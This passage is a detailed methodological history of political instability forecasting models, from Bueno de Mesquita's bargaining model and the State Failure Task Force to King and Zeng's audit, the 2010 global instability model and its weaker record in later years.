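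These results also show why accurate forecasts are weak evidence for the theory behind a model. In the expected-utility model and the weighted mean, an actor that cares more about an issue has more influence over it. In the best version of the Nash solution, such an actor is impatient for a deal and gets less. Both the weighted mean and this version of the Nash solution predicted EU decisions fairly well, despite these opposite assumptions.

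Schneider, Finke and Bailer also used data in which the outcomes were already known and which other teams had been analyzing for years. By then, researchers could keep revising their models against the same test, which created a risk of second-order overfitting. The best remedy is to test models on new cases. Thomson later compared a procedural model and several bargaining models, including two variants of the Nash solution, in a study of how the EU's enlargement to 27 members had changed its decisions.

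### Attempts to rebuild the model

In most of these comparisons, Bueno de Mesquita supplied his model's forecasts himself or worked with people who had access to it. Scholz and colleagues worked for Australia's defense research organization. They tried to rebuild the original model from his publications alone, to see whether it suited software agents that make decisions in groups.

The rebuilt version of Bueno de Mesquita's program had to combine formulas from papers published over more than 20 years, some of which contradicted each other. For the 1994 case on car emission standards, he had published graphs showing which countries would gain from challenging which others. The rebuilt program put every country in the same quarter of the graph as he had, for both Belgium and France. Its developers calculated that random placement would do this for one such graph about four times in a million.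 But a program that uses the same inputs and mostly the same formulas should do far better than random placement.

The third published graph, for the Netherlands, matched the rebuilt program's results for Luxembourg instead, so Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was a mistake.

The match also depended on a guess about Q, the probability that an unchallenged actor stays where it is. The 1994 publication gave no value for Q, so they used 1. When they tried 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quarters of the graph for the Netherlands.

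The rebuilt program also failed to settle on an answer. It gave 8.4 years after the first round, close to Bueno de Mesquita's first forecast of 8.35. His second forecast held steady at 9.05, but the rebuilt program gave 9.9 for the next four rounds, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The real answer was 8.83 years, so a modeler who already knew it could stop after the seventh round and report an almost perfect forecast. The mean position stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 throughout.

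The attempt failed completely on an example from a 1997 paper. Neither value of Q produced anything like the published results, although the 1994 and 1997 papers appeared to describe the same model. Scholz and colleagues decided that it was too early to use the model in software agents. Their work leaves open whether the original program was accurate, but it shows that the publications do not contain enough information to reproduce the program reliably, despite Bueno de Mesquita's assurance that they do.

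Access has improved since then. Bueno de Mesquita put versions of the new model online, including one that academics and students can use for research, so outsiders can at least run it on their own cases. KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center, released an open-source toolkit called KTAB, which includes a bargaining model of the same family. Users can read its code, change a rule such as the value of Q, and see how much the forecast changes. But KTAB is a separate program, so its forecasts cannot confirm or refute the record of the software the CIA used.

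## The State Failure Task Force and its first outside audit, 1994 to 2001

In 1994 the CIA began paying for the State Failure Task Force, a forecasting project that Vice President Al Gore had requested. Outsiders could inspect this project, but they had no way to check the agency's earlier evaluation of Bueno de Mesquita's model. The task force's academic members included the sociologist Jack Goldstone and the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. They worked with staff from SAIC, a government contractor, and used no intelligence reports.

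The task force looked for conditions that, two years before a crisis, distinguished the countries heading for one from those that stayed stable. *U.S. News and World Report* covered its findings in 1996, under a headline about why countries fall apart.

### What counted as failure

The task force published three reports, in 1995, 1998 and 2000. In the second, Esty, Goldstone and colleagues (1998), *State Failure Task Force Report: Phase II Findings*, the members describe four types of crisis: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, "adverse or disruptive" changes of regime, and genocides or politicides (mass killings of political opponents). One crisis often led to another, so they merged linked events into a single case. That is why the totals in this table are smaller than the sums of the types:

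| Type of crisis | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary war | 41 | 50 |
| Ethnic war | 60 | 59 |
| Regime change | 80 | 88 |
| Genocide or politicide | 46 | 36 |
| Cases after merging | 113 | 127 |

"State failure" therefore covered much more than the collapse of a government, as in Somalia. Regime changes were the largest group of cases, and they included Belarus in 1995 and 1996. Its president had stripped the legislature of its power, but the state still collected taxes and policed the streets.

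The task force had to use judgment in deciding which cases to include. It left Northern Ireland out of its global analysis because the conflict was too small, and it treated decades of separate rebellions in India as one event. It dropped several genocides from its first list after deciding that the killings had not been part of a systematic policy. The US government required it to leave out the United States. King wrote in 2005 that New Orleans had briefly met the task force's definition of state failure after Hurricane Katrina, and he doubted that any of the models could have forecast it.

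The task force also revised the dates of some crises. In a pilot study of 12 African cases, eight of them crises, researchers tracked daily news events over the two years before each crisis and changed the starting dates of four crises because of what they saw. The new dates may be more accurate, but a starting date chosen by looking at the warning signs will tend to fall just after them, so the same cases can no longer fairly test whether those signs give warning.

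### From 600 variables to three

For its first report, the task force considered about 600 variables. It kept 75 that experts thought relevant and that had reasonably complete data. The researchers tested each of these separately, narrowed the list to 31, and then tried combinations of up to 14. Their main method was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

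The best model needed only three inputs:

- **Infant mortality**, relative to the world average for that year.
- **Trade openness**, meaning imports plus exports as a share of the economy.
- **Level of democracy**, which at first simply divided countries into more and less democratic.

The members compared infant mortality to the canary in a coal mine because it reflects general living conditions. They did not think that infant deaths cause governments to fall, and they found that income per person predicted failure almost as well.

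In its second report, the task force divided countries into full democracies, partial democracies and autocracies. A partial democracy might, for example, hold elections but have a president whose power nobody can check. Other things being equal, partial democracies were on average three times as likely to fail as full democracies or autocracies. Infant mortality above the world median also tripled the risk, and above-average trade openness halved it. In a separate six-input model for sub-Saharan Africa, partial democracies were 11 times as likely to fail as autocracies.

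The task force made modest claims of accuracy. It wrote that with the three variables of the first model, "roughly two-thirds of historical failure and nonfailure cases could be accurately classified". The second report gave the accuracy "of predicting case outcomes" as "about two-thirds", and the African model did about as well. The members put "predictive" in quotation marks when describing how they had estimated this accuracy, and they cautioned that general models of this kind are less useful for forecasting events in an individual country. The third report, Goldstone, Gurr and colleagues (2000), *State Failure Task Force Report: Phase III Findings*, appeared in September 2000.

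An accuracy of two-thirds is still hard to interpret. The first model's test had 113 failures and 339 stable cases, so a rule that always predicted stability would have scored higher, at 75 percent, without warning of any failure.

The figure also came from a hindcast, since the researchers had used the same history to choose the variables. If 75 irrelevant variables each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, about four of them will. The task force knew that its results might be accidents of the data. For the second report it updated the list of failures, drew two new sets of stable cases and tried three statistical methods, and the same three variables ranked highest each time. This is good evidence that they are related to instability, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because many of the failures were the same as before.

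The choice of stable cases probably made the test easier, too. A country counted as stable in a given year only if it had no crisis in the following five years. If it was three or four years from a civil war, it was neither a failure nor a stable case, and the researchers left that year out. Such countries are likely to resemble the ones that fail in two years, so they are among the hardest to classify. An official using the model in real time can't leave them out, because nobody knows yet which countries they are.

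### Case-control sampling

The task force built its sample with a case-control design, a method from medicine in which researchers studying a rare disease compare everyone who has it with a small sample of healthy people. For each failure, the task force took the country's data from two years before the crisis. It then randomly selected three countries that were stable at that time and recorded the same kinds of data for them.

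The method greatly reduces the data researchers must collect. Collecting 20 facts about each of 7,500 country-years, for example, would require 150,000 facts. Using only 140 failures and three stable cases for each would reduce the total to 11,200. King and Zeng estimate in a companion paper, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), that sampling this way can save up to 99 percent of the variable costs of collecting data.

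Failures make up a quarter of the sample but only about 2 percent of all country-years, so a model fitted to the sample gives probabilities of failure that are too high.

The invented set of 1,000 country-years from the start of this history shows how this happens. Suppose that half of the onsets occur in a high-risk group, such as poor partial democracies, which contains only a tenth of the stable cases. The researcher keeps all 20 onsets and samples 60 of the stable cases:

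| | Onsets | Stable cases | Stable cases sampled | Actual risk | Risk in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 10 | 98 | 6 | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| All others | 10 | 882 | 54 | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 60 | 2% | 25% |

In the sample, 10 of the 16 high-risk cases are onsets of state failure, so the model gives a country in this group a 62.5 percent chance of failing. The actual chance is 10 in 108, or about 9 percent.

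The error is easy to repair if the researcher knows the base rate. Each stable case in the sample stands for about 16 real ones (980 divided by 60). The six stable cases in the high-risk group therefore represent 98, which gives the right answer. For a logistic regression, the general rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

Corrected odds = model's odds × [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − s) / s]

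Here t is the true share of failures and s is their share of the sample. With t at 0.02 and s at 0.25, the rule divides the odds by about 16. The model's odds for the high-risk group are 10 to 6, or 1.67. The corrected odds are 0.102, a probability of 9.3 percent.

The task force could have made this correction without collecting new data. It had recorded whether each country failed in each year, including countries it had not sampled, so it could have calculated the base rate directly.

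### What the audit found

Gary King of Harvard University and Langche Zeng of George Washington University published their audit in the journal *World Politics* in 2001. They called it the first independent scholarly evaluation of the task force's work and said they had no formal or informal relationship with the task force or the CIA.

King and Zeng concluded that the published probabilities were too large, that the estimates of what causes state failure were biased in unpredictable directions, and that the task force had exaggerated its forecasting performance. They also considered the task force's data on state failure the best and most carefully collected in existence.

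The missing correction did the most damage. These are some of the figures from the second report, before and after King and Zeng corrected them:

| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure, Brazil | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Risk of failure, Somalia | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Level at which the model predicts failure | 0.26 | 0.016 |

The correction divides the odds in each row by about 21, which is the right amount if failures make up about 1.6 percent of country-years. King and Zeng picked these few familiar and unfamiliar countries as examples, but they found every published probability highly biased.

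An official who read that Brazil had a 72 percent chance of failing would reasonably expect a crisis there. At the corrected figure of 11 percent, failure is unlikely, although the risk is still about seven times the average. The correction does not change the order of the countries, because it divides every country's odds by the same number. Brazil still ranks as riskier than Somalia, and a government that used the model only to decide which countries to watch most closely would have chosen the same ones.

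The last row of the table matters more for the accuracy claim. The task force predicted failure for any country with a published probability above 0.26, but the corrected figure is only 0.016. That is close to the base rate, so the task force was in effect predicting failure for almost any country with above-average risk.

Because state failures are rare, the model would produce many false alarms in practice. Suppose it was right about two-thirds of the failures and two-thirds of the stable cases. In the first report's sample, it would have flagged about 75 of the 113 failures and 113 of the 339 stable cases, so 40 percent of its flags would have been correct. Among 1,000 real country-years with 20 onsets of failure, it would flag about 13 onsets and 327 stable cases, so only 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

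### How many false alarms is one failure worth?

A low warning level can still be sensible if missing a failure is very costly. King and Zeng expressed this with a number, C, which is how many times worse it is to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm. If p is the probability of failure, a government should act when p × C is greater than 1 − p. This means acting when:

p > 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the warning level should be 0.25. The task force used 0.26 in its report and 0.25 in its later data, and King and Zeng tentatively suggested that it may have intended this three-to-one ratio. Because the task force had not corrected its probabilities, the actual ratio was about 60 to one.

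They objected that the task force had chosen 60 without knowing it, not that the number was too high. They wrote that people living in a country at risk might think it too low, and they proposed surveying policymakers to find out what values they hold. A user can choose the number sensibly only if the probabilities are right.

### The neural-network reanalysis

King and Zeng then tried to build a better model from the same data. In an ordinary logistic regression, a given change in trade openness multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every country, unless the researcher adds a term to let it vary. Results in the task force's first report suggested that this was too simple, since infant mortality had a much stronger effect in democracies than elsewhere, and trade mattered more in less democratic countries.

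A neural network can learn such combinations from the data. It passes the inputs through a layer of intermediate units, each combining them differently, and turns the results into a probability. But the number of possible combinations grows very fast as variables are added. King and Zeng point out that ten variables with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, and the task force had fewer than 130 failures to learn from. A network that is too flexible will fit chance patterns in such a small dataset.

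They used two safeguards. They kept the networks small, with three to ten intermediate units, and limited how sharply the probabilities could change with the inputs. They also averaged 13 networks with different settings, which they called a committee, to reduce the effect of any one network's quirks. They added some variables and handled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, in which a program fills the gaps several times with plausible values and repeats the analysis on each completed dataset.

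They scored the models' forecasts on cases not used for fitting, and this holdout test was harder than the task force's hindcast. They also made the comparison fair by using the *corrected* version of the task force's model, since the uncorrected one would have been easy to beat. Their model did better whatever value of C the user chose. A comparison at only one warning level would have been less convincing, because they could have picked the level that favored their model.

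King and Zeng ranked the base-rate correction as the change that most affected the results, followed by the neural networks, the averaging, the extra variables and the treatment of missing data. Since the correction cannot alter the order of the countries, any improvement in that order must have come from the other four changes. King and Zeng's model beat the corrected model at every value of C only when it included all four.

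The task force had also tried neural networks and got about the same two-thirds accuracy as with logistic regression. So changing the technique does not by itself guarantee an improvement.

King and Zeng described their results as the first accurate forecasts of state failure, while calling the whole enterprise highly uncertain. They were now building models as well as auditing them, so the usual doubts about model builders' claims apply to them too. They chose the settings of the 13 networks from experience and "some preliminary analyses", a step at which test data can influence a model, and they already knew how the test years had turned out. However, they published the exact settings, including the random numbers that started each network, so that anyone could repeat the work.

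### The task force's answer

The task force sent King and Zeng collective written comments before publication, and one point, about statements such as "partial democracies are three times as likely to fail", changed how they presented their findings. King and Zeng had assumed that the task force calculated these relative risks by dividing one uncorrected probability by another. In the invented example, the sampling would then make the high-risk group's relative risk appear to be 4 (62.5 / 15.6), when it is actually about 8.3 (9.3 / 1.1).

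The task force explained that it had sometimes used an odds ratio instead, which is the odds for one group divided by the odds for the other. This is (10/6) / (10/54) = 9 in the sample and (10/98) / (10/882) = 9 in the full data. The two match because sampling reduces the number of stable cases in both groups by the same proportion. Because failures are rare, 9 is fairly close to the true relative risk of 8.3.

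King and Zeng accepted in a footnote that some of the task force's relative risks were more accurate than their article indicated if the task force had used this method in its reports. They added that the reports never mentioned odds ratios, that the approximation is exact only if failures never happen, and that it did not correct relative risks calculated from the published probabilities. The task force's defense is reasonable for some of its statements about which conditions are dangerous, but it does not apply to the 72 percent for Brazil.

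### Why outsiders could check this system

A team of experienced researchers made this error in a report for the US government, although the method was standard and the error had a known remedy. Someone outside the team had to find it, and several features of the project made that possible.

Because the task force used no intelligence reports, it could publish its work. The full second report listed its probabilities and described the sampling, and the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5* carried long excerpts in 1999. King and Zeng did not need the raw data to correct the figures, and they noted that a reader with a pocket calculator could do the same for every other country in the published tables.

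King and Zeng needed the data to test whether a different model would forecast better, and two task force members, the political scientists Robert Bates and Monty Marshall, gave them a copy. Bates had also suggested the audit. Releasing the data publicly was apparently harder, since King and Zeng thank four people in the office of Harvard's lawyers for helping to make it possible. The data then went online, so other researchers could check their work.

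The CIA has not published its files on Policon, so outsiders could not find a mistake in them, even one as large as the mistake in the task force's probabilities.

The task force later adopted the correction. Its new name, the Political Instability Task Force, also suits its broad list of crises better.

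## The 2010 global instability model and its later decline

The renamed task force published its best-known model in January 2010. Goldstone and colleagues reported that it could distinguish, two years ahead and with "over 80% accuracy", countries that would suffer an onset of instability from those that would stay stable. The task force's first model was about two-thirds accurate. The team also answered the main complaints in King and Zeng's audit by correcting its risk estimates for the sampling and testing the model on nearly every country in the world.

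### How the model worked

The types of crisis were much the same as before: civil wars, mass killings and adverse regime changes. A civil war counted only if it killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. An adverse regime change usually meant a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). A collapse of central authority (as in Somalia) or a takeover by a radical revolutionary regime (as in Iran in 1979) also counted.

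Of the 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, the team could use 117. The other 24 began too early, or in countries too new, to have reliable data from two years before. The researchers again matched each onset with three stable cases, or controls, from the same region and year, for a total of 351 controls. For an African onset in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four countries using data from 1967. Because of this matching, a model can't score well just by predicting more crises in Africa than in Europe. The researchers drew two more sets of controls in the same way, and the results hardly changed.

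They then searched for the combination of variables that best separated the onsets from the controls. A variable could be statistically significant and still be of no use to them if it made no real difference to accuracy, which is a sensible rule for a forecasting model. Four variables survived:

- **Regime type**, in five categories.
- **Infant mortality**, relative to the world average. The odds of an onset were nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.
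- **Conflict in neighboring countries**, which counts only if at least four bordering states have a major civil or ethnic conflict.
- **State-led discrimination** against at least one minority, which roughly doubled the odds.

Trade openness, one of the three inputs of the first model, no longer helped, so the team dropped it.

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor. Many scholars had treated the whole middle of the Polity scale as one category, "anocracy". Goldstone and colleagues thought this lumped very different governments together. They went back to two of the components behind the Polity score, how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how competitive its politics is, and sorted governments by those:

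| Regime type | Description | Odds of an onset, compared with full autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for power, and little freedom to take part in politics (North Korea) | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | Competitive elections or substantial participation, but not both (Jordan) | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but not fully free or fair, or participation not fully open | 6.2 |
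| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, with sharply polarized blocs that refuse to compromise (Venezuela in the early 2000s) | 36.9 |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections and open participation (Costa Rica) | 2.7 |

The 36.9 figure is striking but imprecise, with a margin of error from 13.5 to 101. The figure for full democracies is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so on this evidence they were about as stable as full autocracies.

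To turn the scores into yes-or-no forecasts, the team chose a cutoff at which the model was about equally accurate on onsets and controls. It classified 94 of the 117 onsets (80 percent) and 287 of the 351 controls (82 percent) correctly, which is the source of the "over 80%" claim. Equalizing the error rates is a reasonable safeguard because it prevents a model from scoring well by predicting stability everywhere.

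However, the article's description of this step could mislead a careful reader. It defines the false positive rate as the share of countries above the cut point that stay stable. By that definition, the rate in the sample is 41 percent, since 64 of the 158 flagged cases were controls. The team's limit of about 18 percent actually applied to the share of stable cases that the model flagged. Someone who confuses the two will think that four out of five warnings come true.

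The researchers had expected to need a complicated model, and separate ones for wars and for the fall of democracies. They tried neural networks again and still found no substantial gain over regression. When they used data from four years before an onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75 percent. This suggests that the model mostly identifies countries in lasting danger and does little to predict when the crisis will come.

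### The test on 1995 to 2004

The 80 percent figure describes a sample in which a quarter of the cases are onsets. In a more important test, Goldstone and colleagues simulated the forecasts an analyst could have made with the model starting in 1994. To forecast 1995, they set the weights using data through 1994, then ranked the world's countries by risk according to their condition in 1993. They repeated this for each of the ten years tested, adding the new year's data each time. They excluded countries already in crisis and those less than two years old, which left 1,246 country-years, or about 125 countries a year. They counted the top fifth of each ranking as forecasts of instability.

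| | Onset followed | Stability followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model placed 18 of the 21 onsets (86 percent) in the top fifth and 14 in the top tenth. A random ranking would have put about four in the top fifth.

The same table contains 233 false alarms. Of the 251 warnings, 18 were followed by instability within the two years, a precision of about 7 percent against a base rate of 1.7 percent. Overall accuracy is 81 percent, while a rule that always predicts stability would have scored 98 percent.

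Goldstone and colleagues also report that the model correctly placed 81 percent of the stable cases outside the top fifth. This figure follows almost entirely from arithmetic. When onsets are very rare, anyone who flags a fifth of all countries will leave about four-fifths of the stable ones unflagged. With 251 flags, the figure would have been 79.5 percent if the model had missed every onset and 81.2 percent if it had caught them all. Only the count of onsets it caught, 18 out of 21, is evidence about the model's skill.

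In the case-control sample, 87 percent of cases in the highest tenth of estimated risk had an onset two years later. In the test on all countries, an onset followed about 11 percent of the country-years in the top tenth (14 of roughly 125). The team had corrected the model's estimates for the sampling, but the article's chart of observed outcomes still showed the uncorrected 87 percent.

A precision of 7 percent can still be useful. The list averaged about 25 countries a year, and 18 of the decade's 21 onsets occurred in listed countries. An agency with enough staff to study 25 countries closely would usually have been studying the ones where onsets occurred. The risk was about four times the average for a flagged country and only 0.3 percent for an unflagged one, so the agency could have given the other hundred countries less attention and missed few onsets.

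Under King and Zeng's rule, acting on one of these flags makes sense if missing an onset is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending a diplomat to ask questions easily meets that standard, but suspending an aid program may not.

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. These estimates may be too high because they draw partly on the case-control samples, but it was still reasonable to watch a country that collapsed in the fourth year.

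It is harder to say how much of this needed a model. For the test, the team added each country's region to the four inputs, because the matching had removed regional differences from the original version. Ten of the 21 onsets were in sub-Saharan Africa. The article doesn't compare the model with a ranking by region and infant mortality alone, which would have been an obvious simple benchmark. It does compare the model with Fearon and Laitin's variables for explaining civil war, which classified about 71 percent of both classes correctly, against about 82 percent for the task force's model on the same cases. Some of that gap comes from selection, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their variables for accuracy on that body of data and Fearon and Laitin had not.

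### What the builders already knew

The weights in this test came only from earlier data, but the researchers chose the variables using data through 2003. An appendix lists 38 of the variables they tried and rejected, from life expectancy and drought damage to the share of the population in the military. They settled finer details in the same way, such as how to measure a bad neighborhood. They tried the number of neighbors in conflict and several thresholds, and kept "four or more" neighbors in conflict because it gave the greatest accuracy. Only 11 of the 117 onsets met that condition, so a few cases could have decided which measure they kept.

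Goldstone and colleagues answer part of this concern by pointing out that only 200 of the 1,246 country-years had been in the samples they used to build the model. This defends the false alarm count well, since most of the stable cases were new. It defends the hit rate much less well, because that rate depends only on the onsets, and they already had 17 of the 21 onsets in their data.

The other four crises were new to the team, which added them when it updated its list: Guinea in 2000 and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model had placed three of these four in the top fifth. That would happen by luck less than 3 percent of the time, so it is real evidence that the model could forecast. But the evidence is very limited, because three out of four is statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent.

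Knowledge of the outcome could also have affected the ratings. The Polity ratings are human judgments, and Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the project's web page, explains that analysts routinely re-examine recent records and often revisit historical ones. An analyst who knew what happened in 1995 may therefore have set a 1993 rating in the file the team used in 2006. A coder who knows that a country fell apart may judge its earlier politics more factional than a coder at the time would have. There is no evidence that this happened in these 21 cases, but the test could not have detected it.

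The people who rated the governments and those who listed the crises were not independent of each other either. Monty Marshall, one of the eight authors, ran Polity. According to the Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* (2018), he also directed the list of instability episodes from February 2005. Having one expert judge consistently probably makes for better data, but it also means that the same judgment shaped both the warning sign and the event it was supposed to predict.

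In 2008, the political scientist James Vreeland raised a related objection to the model's most powerful category. Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they decide whether a country's politics is factional. Vreeland argued that a model of civil conflict should not use this code, because violence would then be part of both the predictor and the outcome. The finding that factional countries go on to have wars might mean only that violence tends to continue in countries that already have it.

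Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest, from another data set, to the four variables. If the factionalism code had been a proxy for unrest, its effect should have shrunk once the model included direct measures of unrest. Neither its effect nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. This is good evidence against the idea that the code measures only violence, but it would be weaker if the added data missed minor violence that Polity's coders had noticed, since the code would then still contain information that the new measures lacked.

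Vreeland's objection also matters more to a scholar than to a government. A scholar who wants to know why wars start cannot accept early violence as the explanation, but a government that only wants a warning can use it, provided the rating really dates from before the crisis.

The definition of a regime change creates a further overlap. The most common kind of regime change is a fall of six points on a scale that ends at −10. This cannot happen to a full autocracy, which already scores below −4, and autocracies look safer partly for that reason. In the version of the model that covered only regime changes, the odds for factional partial democracies were 157 times those for full autocracies. Some of that ratio comes from the definition, although other kinds of crisis, such as a revolution or the collapse of the state, could still happen in an autocracy.

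### The re-test on 2005 to 2014

The best test of the model was how well it predicted later years. Goldstone and colleagues had published their data and a list of the cases the model got right and wrong, so other researchers could run the same model on new data. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Future is a Moving Target*. For 2005 to 2014, the top fifth of the model's ranking contained only 6 of 17 onsets of instability, a hit rate of 35 percent. A random ranking would catch 20 percent on average.

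| Period | Onsets | In the top fifth | Hit rate | Risk in the top fifth, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 21 | 18 | 86% | about 4 times |
| 2005–2014 | 17 | 6 | 35% | less than 2 times |

The decline is very probably real, even with so few onsets. If the model's true hit rate had been the same in both decades, a drop this large would occur about once in 500 tries. It is less certain that the model kept any skill at all, because a random ranking would catch six or more of 17 onsets about one time in ten.

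The decline would hardly have shown in the model's overall accuracy. If the second decade had the same 1,246 country-years and 251 flags as the first, then with 6 hits and 11 misses the model would still classify 79 percent of all cases correctly, down from 81 percent. A builder could have kept advertising the model as "about 80 percent accurate" after it had lost most of its value as a warning system.

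Bowlsby and colleagues also examined the model's past performance and found that its accuracy varied considerably over the decades, peaking in 1995 to 2004, the same period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. A government that read the 2010 article was therefore seeing results from the model's best decade, though nobody could have known this at the time.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began at the end of 2010 did not account for the decline, because the model's accuracy remained poor even when they were excluded. The uprisings had been an obvious possible explanation because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as the safest kind of regime, so it was bound to do badly on them.

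Their explanation is that the causes of instability change over time. Two findings support it. The model's accuracy also varied within the years its builders had used to develop it, and two other models had similar trouble, one that forecasts nonviolent uprisings and one that forecasts the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Erica Chenoweth, one of the people reporting these problems, had built the model of nonviolent uprisings with Jay Ulfelder, a co-author of the 2010 article.

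The history of the 1990s is consistent with the idea that the causes of instability changed. After the Cold War, many countries adopted elections without settled parties or courts. A model built around partial democracy should do well in a decade when many such governments were failing, but the same weights would identify the wrong countries in a decade when crises had other causes. This explanation is plausible, though the change would have been harder to forecast than it is to explain afterwards.

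Leakage is a second possible cause, and the data cannot fully separate the two. If the researchers unintentionally chose variables that suited 1995 to 2003, the model would perform best in those years and worse in later ones, as it did. But they chose the variables using data going back to 1955, and overfitting alone would not explain why the model was weaker in some earlier decades. Both causes probably contributed. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because in either case the 86 percent hit rate was a poor guide to the next ten years.

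A third possible explanation is successful prevention in countries the model flagged, which would turn correct forecasts into false alarms. But this cannot explain why the number of onsets the model missed rose from 3 to 11, because those occurred in countries it had not flagged.

Goldstone and colleagues had argued from the model's accuracy that political institutions matter more for stability than economic conditions, demography or geography, and had urged other scholars to shift their attention to institutions. Bowlsby and colleagues also concluded that if the model was accurate mainly in one period, its accuracy supports that argument mainly for that period.

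Bowlsby and colleagues ran the re-test after the events, so it was still a holdout test and not a live forecast. But the events had not yet happened when the task force chose its variables. The task force also wanted to show that its model worked, while Bowlsby and colleagues had no stake in it.

### From policy tool to public warning

The task force worked at a time of strong official interest in weak states. *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* (Marshall 2008), which reached a policy audience through the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes President George W. Bush's 2002 statement that failing states now threatened America more than conquering ones. For about a decade after the 2010 article, though, the model was known mostly to specialists. It became widely known when the American political scientist Barbara Walter applied it to the United States.

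Walter served on the task force from 2017 to 2021, and her book *How Civil Wars Start* came out in 2022. In an essay for The New Republic, she explains that the task force tested every variable it could think of, including poverty, inequality and ethnic diversity, and was surprised to find only two that were highly predictive. These were whether a country was an anocracy and whether its parties had formed around ethnic, religious or racial identity. Countries with both features went on a watch list, and Walter argues that the United States would have qualified at the end of 2020. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains Polity, had just downgraded the country to an anocracy after President Donald Trump refused to accept his election defeat.

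The CIA was not involved in this assessment. Walter said in WNYC Studios' *A New Civil War in America?* that the agency is not allowed to study the United States, that the task force never discussed the country, and that she decided on her own to apply the model to it.

Her two-factor version also differs from the published model in ways that matter for the American case. Goldstone and colleagues had dropped the broad category of anocracy because it mixed stable and unstable kinds of government. Their definition of factionalism covers uncompromising blocs of any sort, not just ethnic ones. They also kept infant mortality and conflict in neighboring countries, both of which point to a low risk in the United States. It is rich by world standards, and it has only two land neighbors, so it cannot meet the condition of four neighbors in conflict. The 80 percent figure was obtained using all four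 variables.

Walter puts the risk of civil war for countries on the watch list at about 4 percent a year. She adds that the risk "increases by 4 percent" every year that the two conditions last, until it is extremely high. This can easily be misread as a rise in the annual risk. If both conditions persist, a constant annual risk of 4 percent produces a cumulative risk of about 34 percent over ten years and 56 percent over twenty, but the risk in any single year stays at 4 percent. Walter says the Center had reclassified the United States as a democracy by the end of 2021.

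A group average can be a poor guide to an unusual member of the group. Ulfelder, who had been the task force's research director, held a view close to this. In the Harvard Gazette's *We don't need a civil war to be in serious trouble* (2022), an interview from the month the book appeared, he called a civil war in the United States really unlikely. He said that only a few civil wars begin worldwide in a given year, and almost none in wealthy democracies, with Northern Ireland as one of the rare exceptions. The task force's own list supports his point. Its 141 episodes include the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982 and France in 1958, but very few other countries that were rich at the time.

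Ulfelder worried about political intimidation and street violence, and thought the talk of civil war distracted people from them. He also insisted on asking what "civil war" meant, since scholars usually reserve the term for fighting between organized armed groups that kills at least 1,000 people. A reviewer in the Business Post similarly found the definition of civil war in Walter's book, *How Civil Wars Start*, too loose. A loose definition makes a forecast easier to fulfill. It also means that the model's record doesn't apply to the forecast, because the task force compiled that record using the strict definition.

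Bunker (2023) was more impressed, praising the book's objective analysis in a book review published by the US Army War College and expecting military officers to find it troubling. Walter has been more cautious than some of her readers. She told KPBS (2025), a San Diego broadcaster, that she did not expect a civil war in the near future.

The accuracy claim was still circulating in September 2026. In *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model*, a political newsletter that presents American decline as an argument for leaving the union, Armitage (2026) placed the United States in the model's highest-risk category. Armitage wrote that the task force had tested the model on every country of more than half a million people from 1955 to 2003, and that the model was right more than 80 percent of the time. That figure comes from the 117 onsets and their matched controls. The test on all countries covered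 ten years, and 93 percent of the model's warnings in that test were false alarms.

The newsletter also repeats the article's result that the odds of instability are more than thirty times as high in a factional partial democracy as in a plain dictatorship, but the odds for a dictatorship are very low. If a dictatorship had a 0.2 percent chance of an onset of instability, odds 37 times as high would mean a chance of about 7 percent.

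The next day, Crosscheck's fact-check *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) rated the claim "Mixed" because the United States had met the model's highest-risk criteria in 2020, but academics, not the CIA, had done the scoring. That correction is fair, but a reader deciding how worried to be would have found it more useful to know that the model had predicted only 6 of 17 onsets in the most recent decade with a published test.

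### The task force since 2012

By then the task force had largely disappeared from public view. Goldstone left in 2012. George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page still links to the 2010 article but refers readers to the Center for Systemic Peace for anything later. A private company, Societal-Systems Research, has managed the list of crises since August 2010. The task force was still active when Walter's service ended in 2021, but in early 2020 it had stopped paying for Polity, which supplied the model's most important input.

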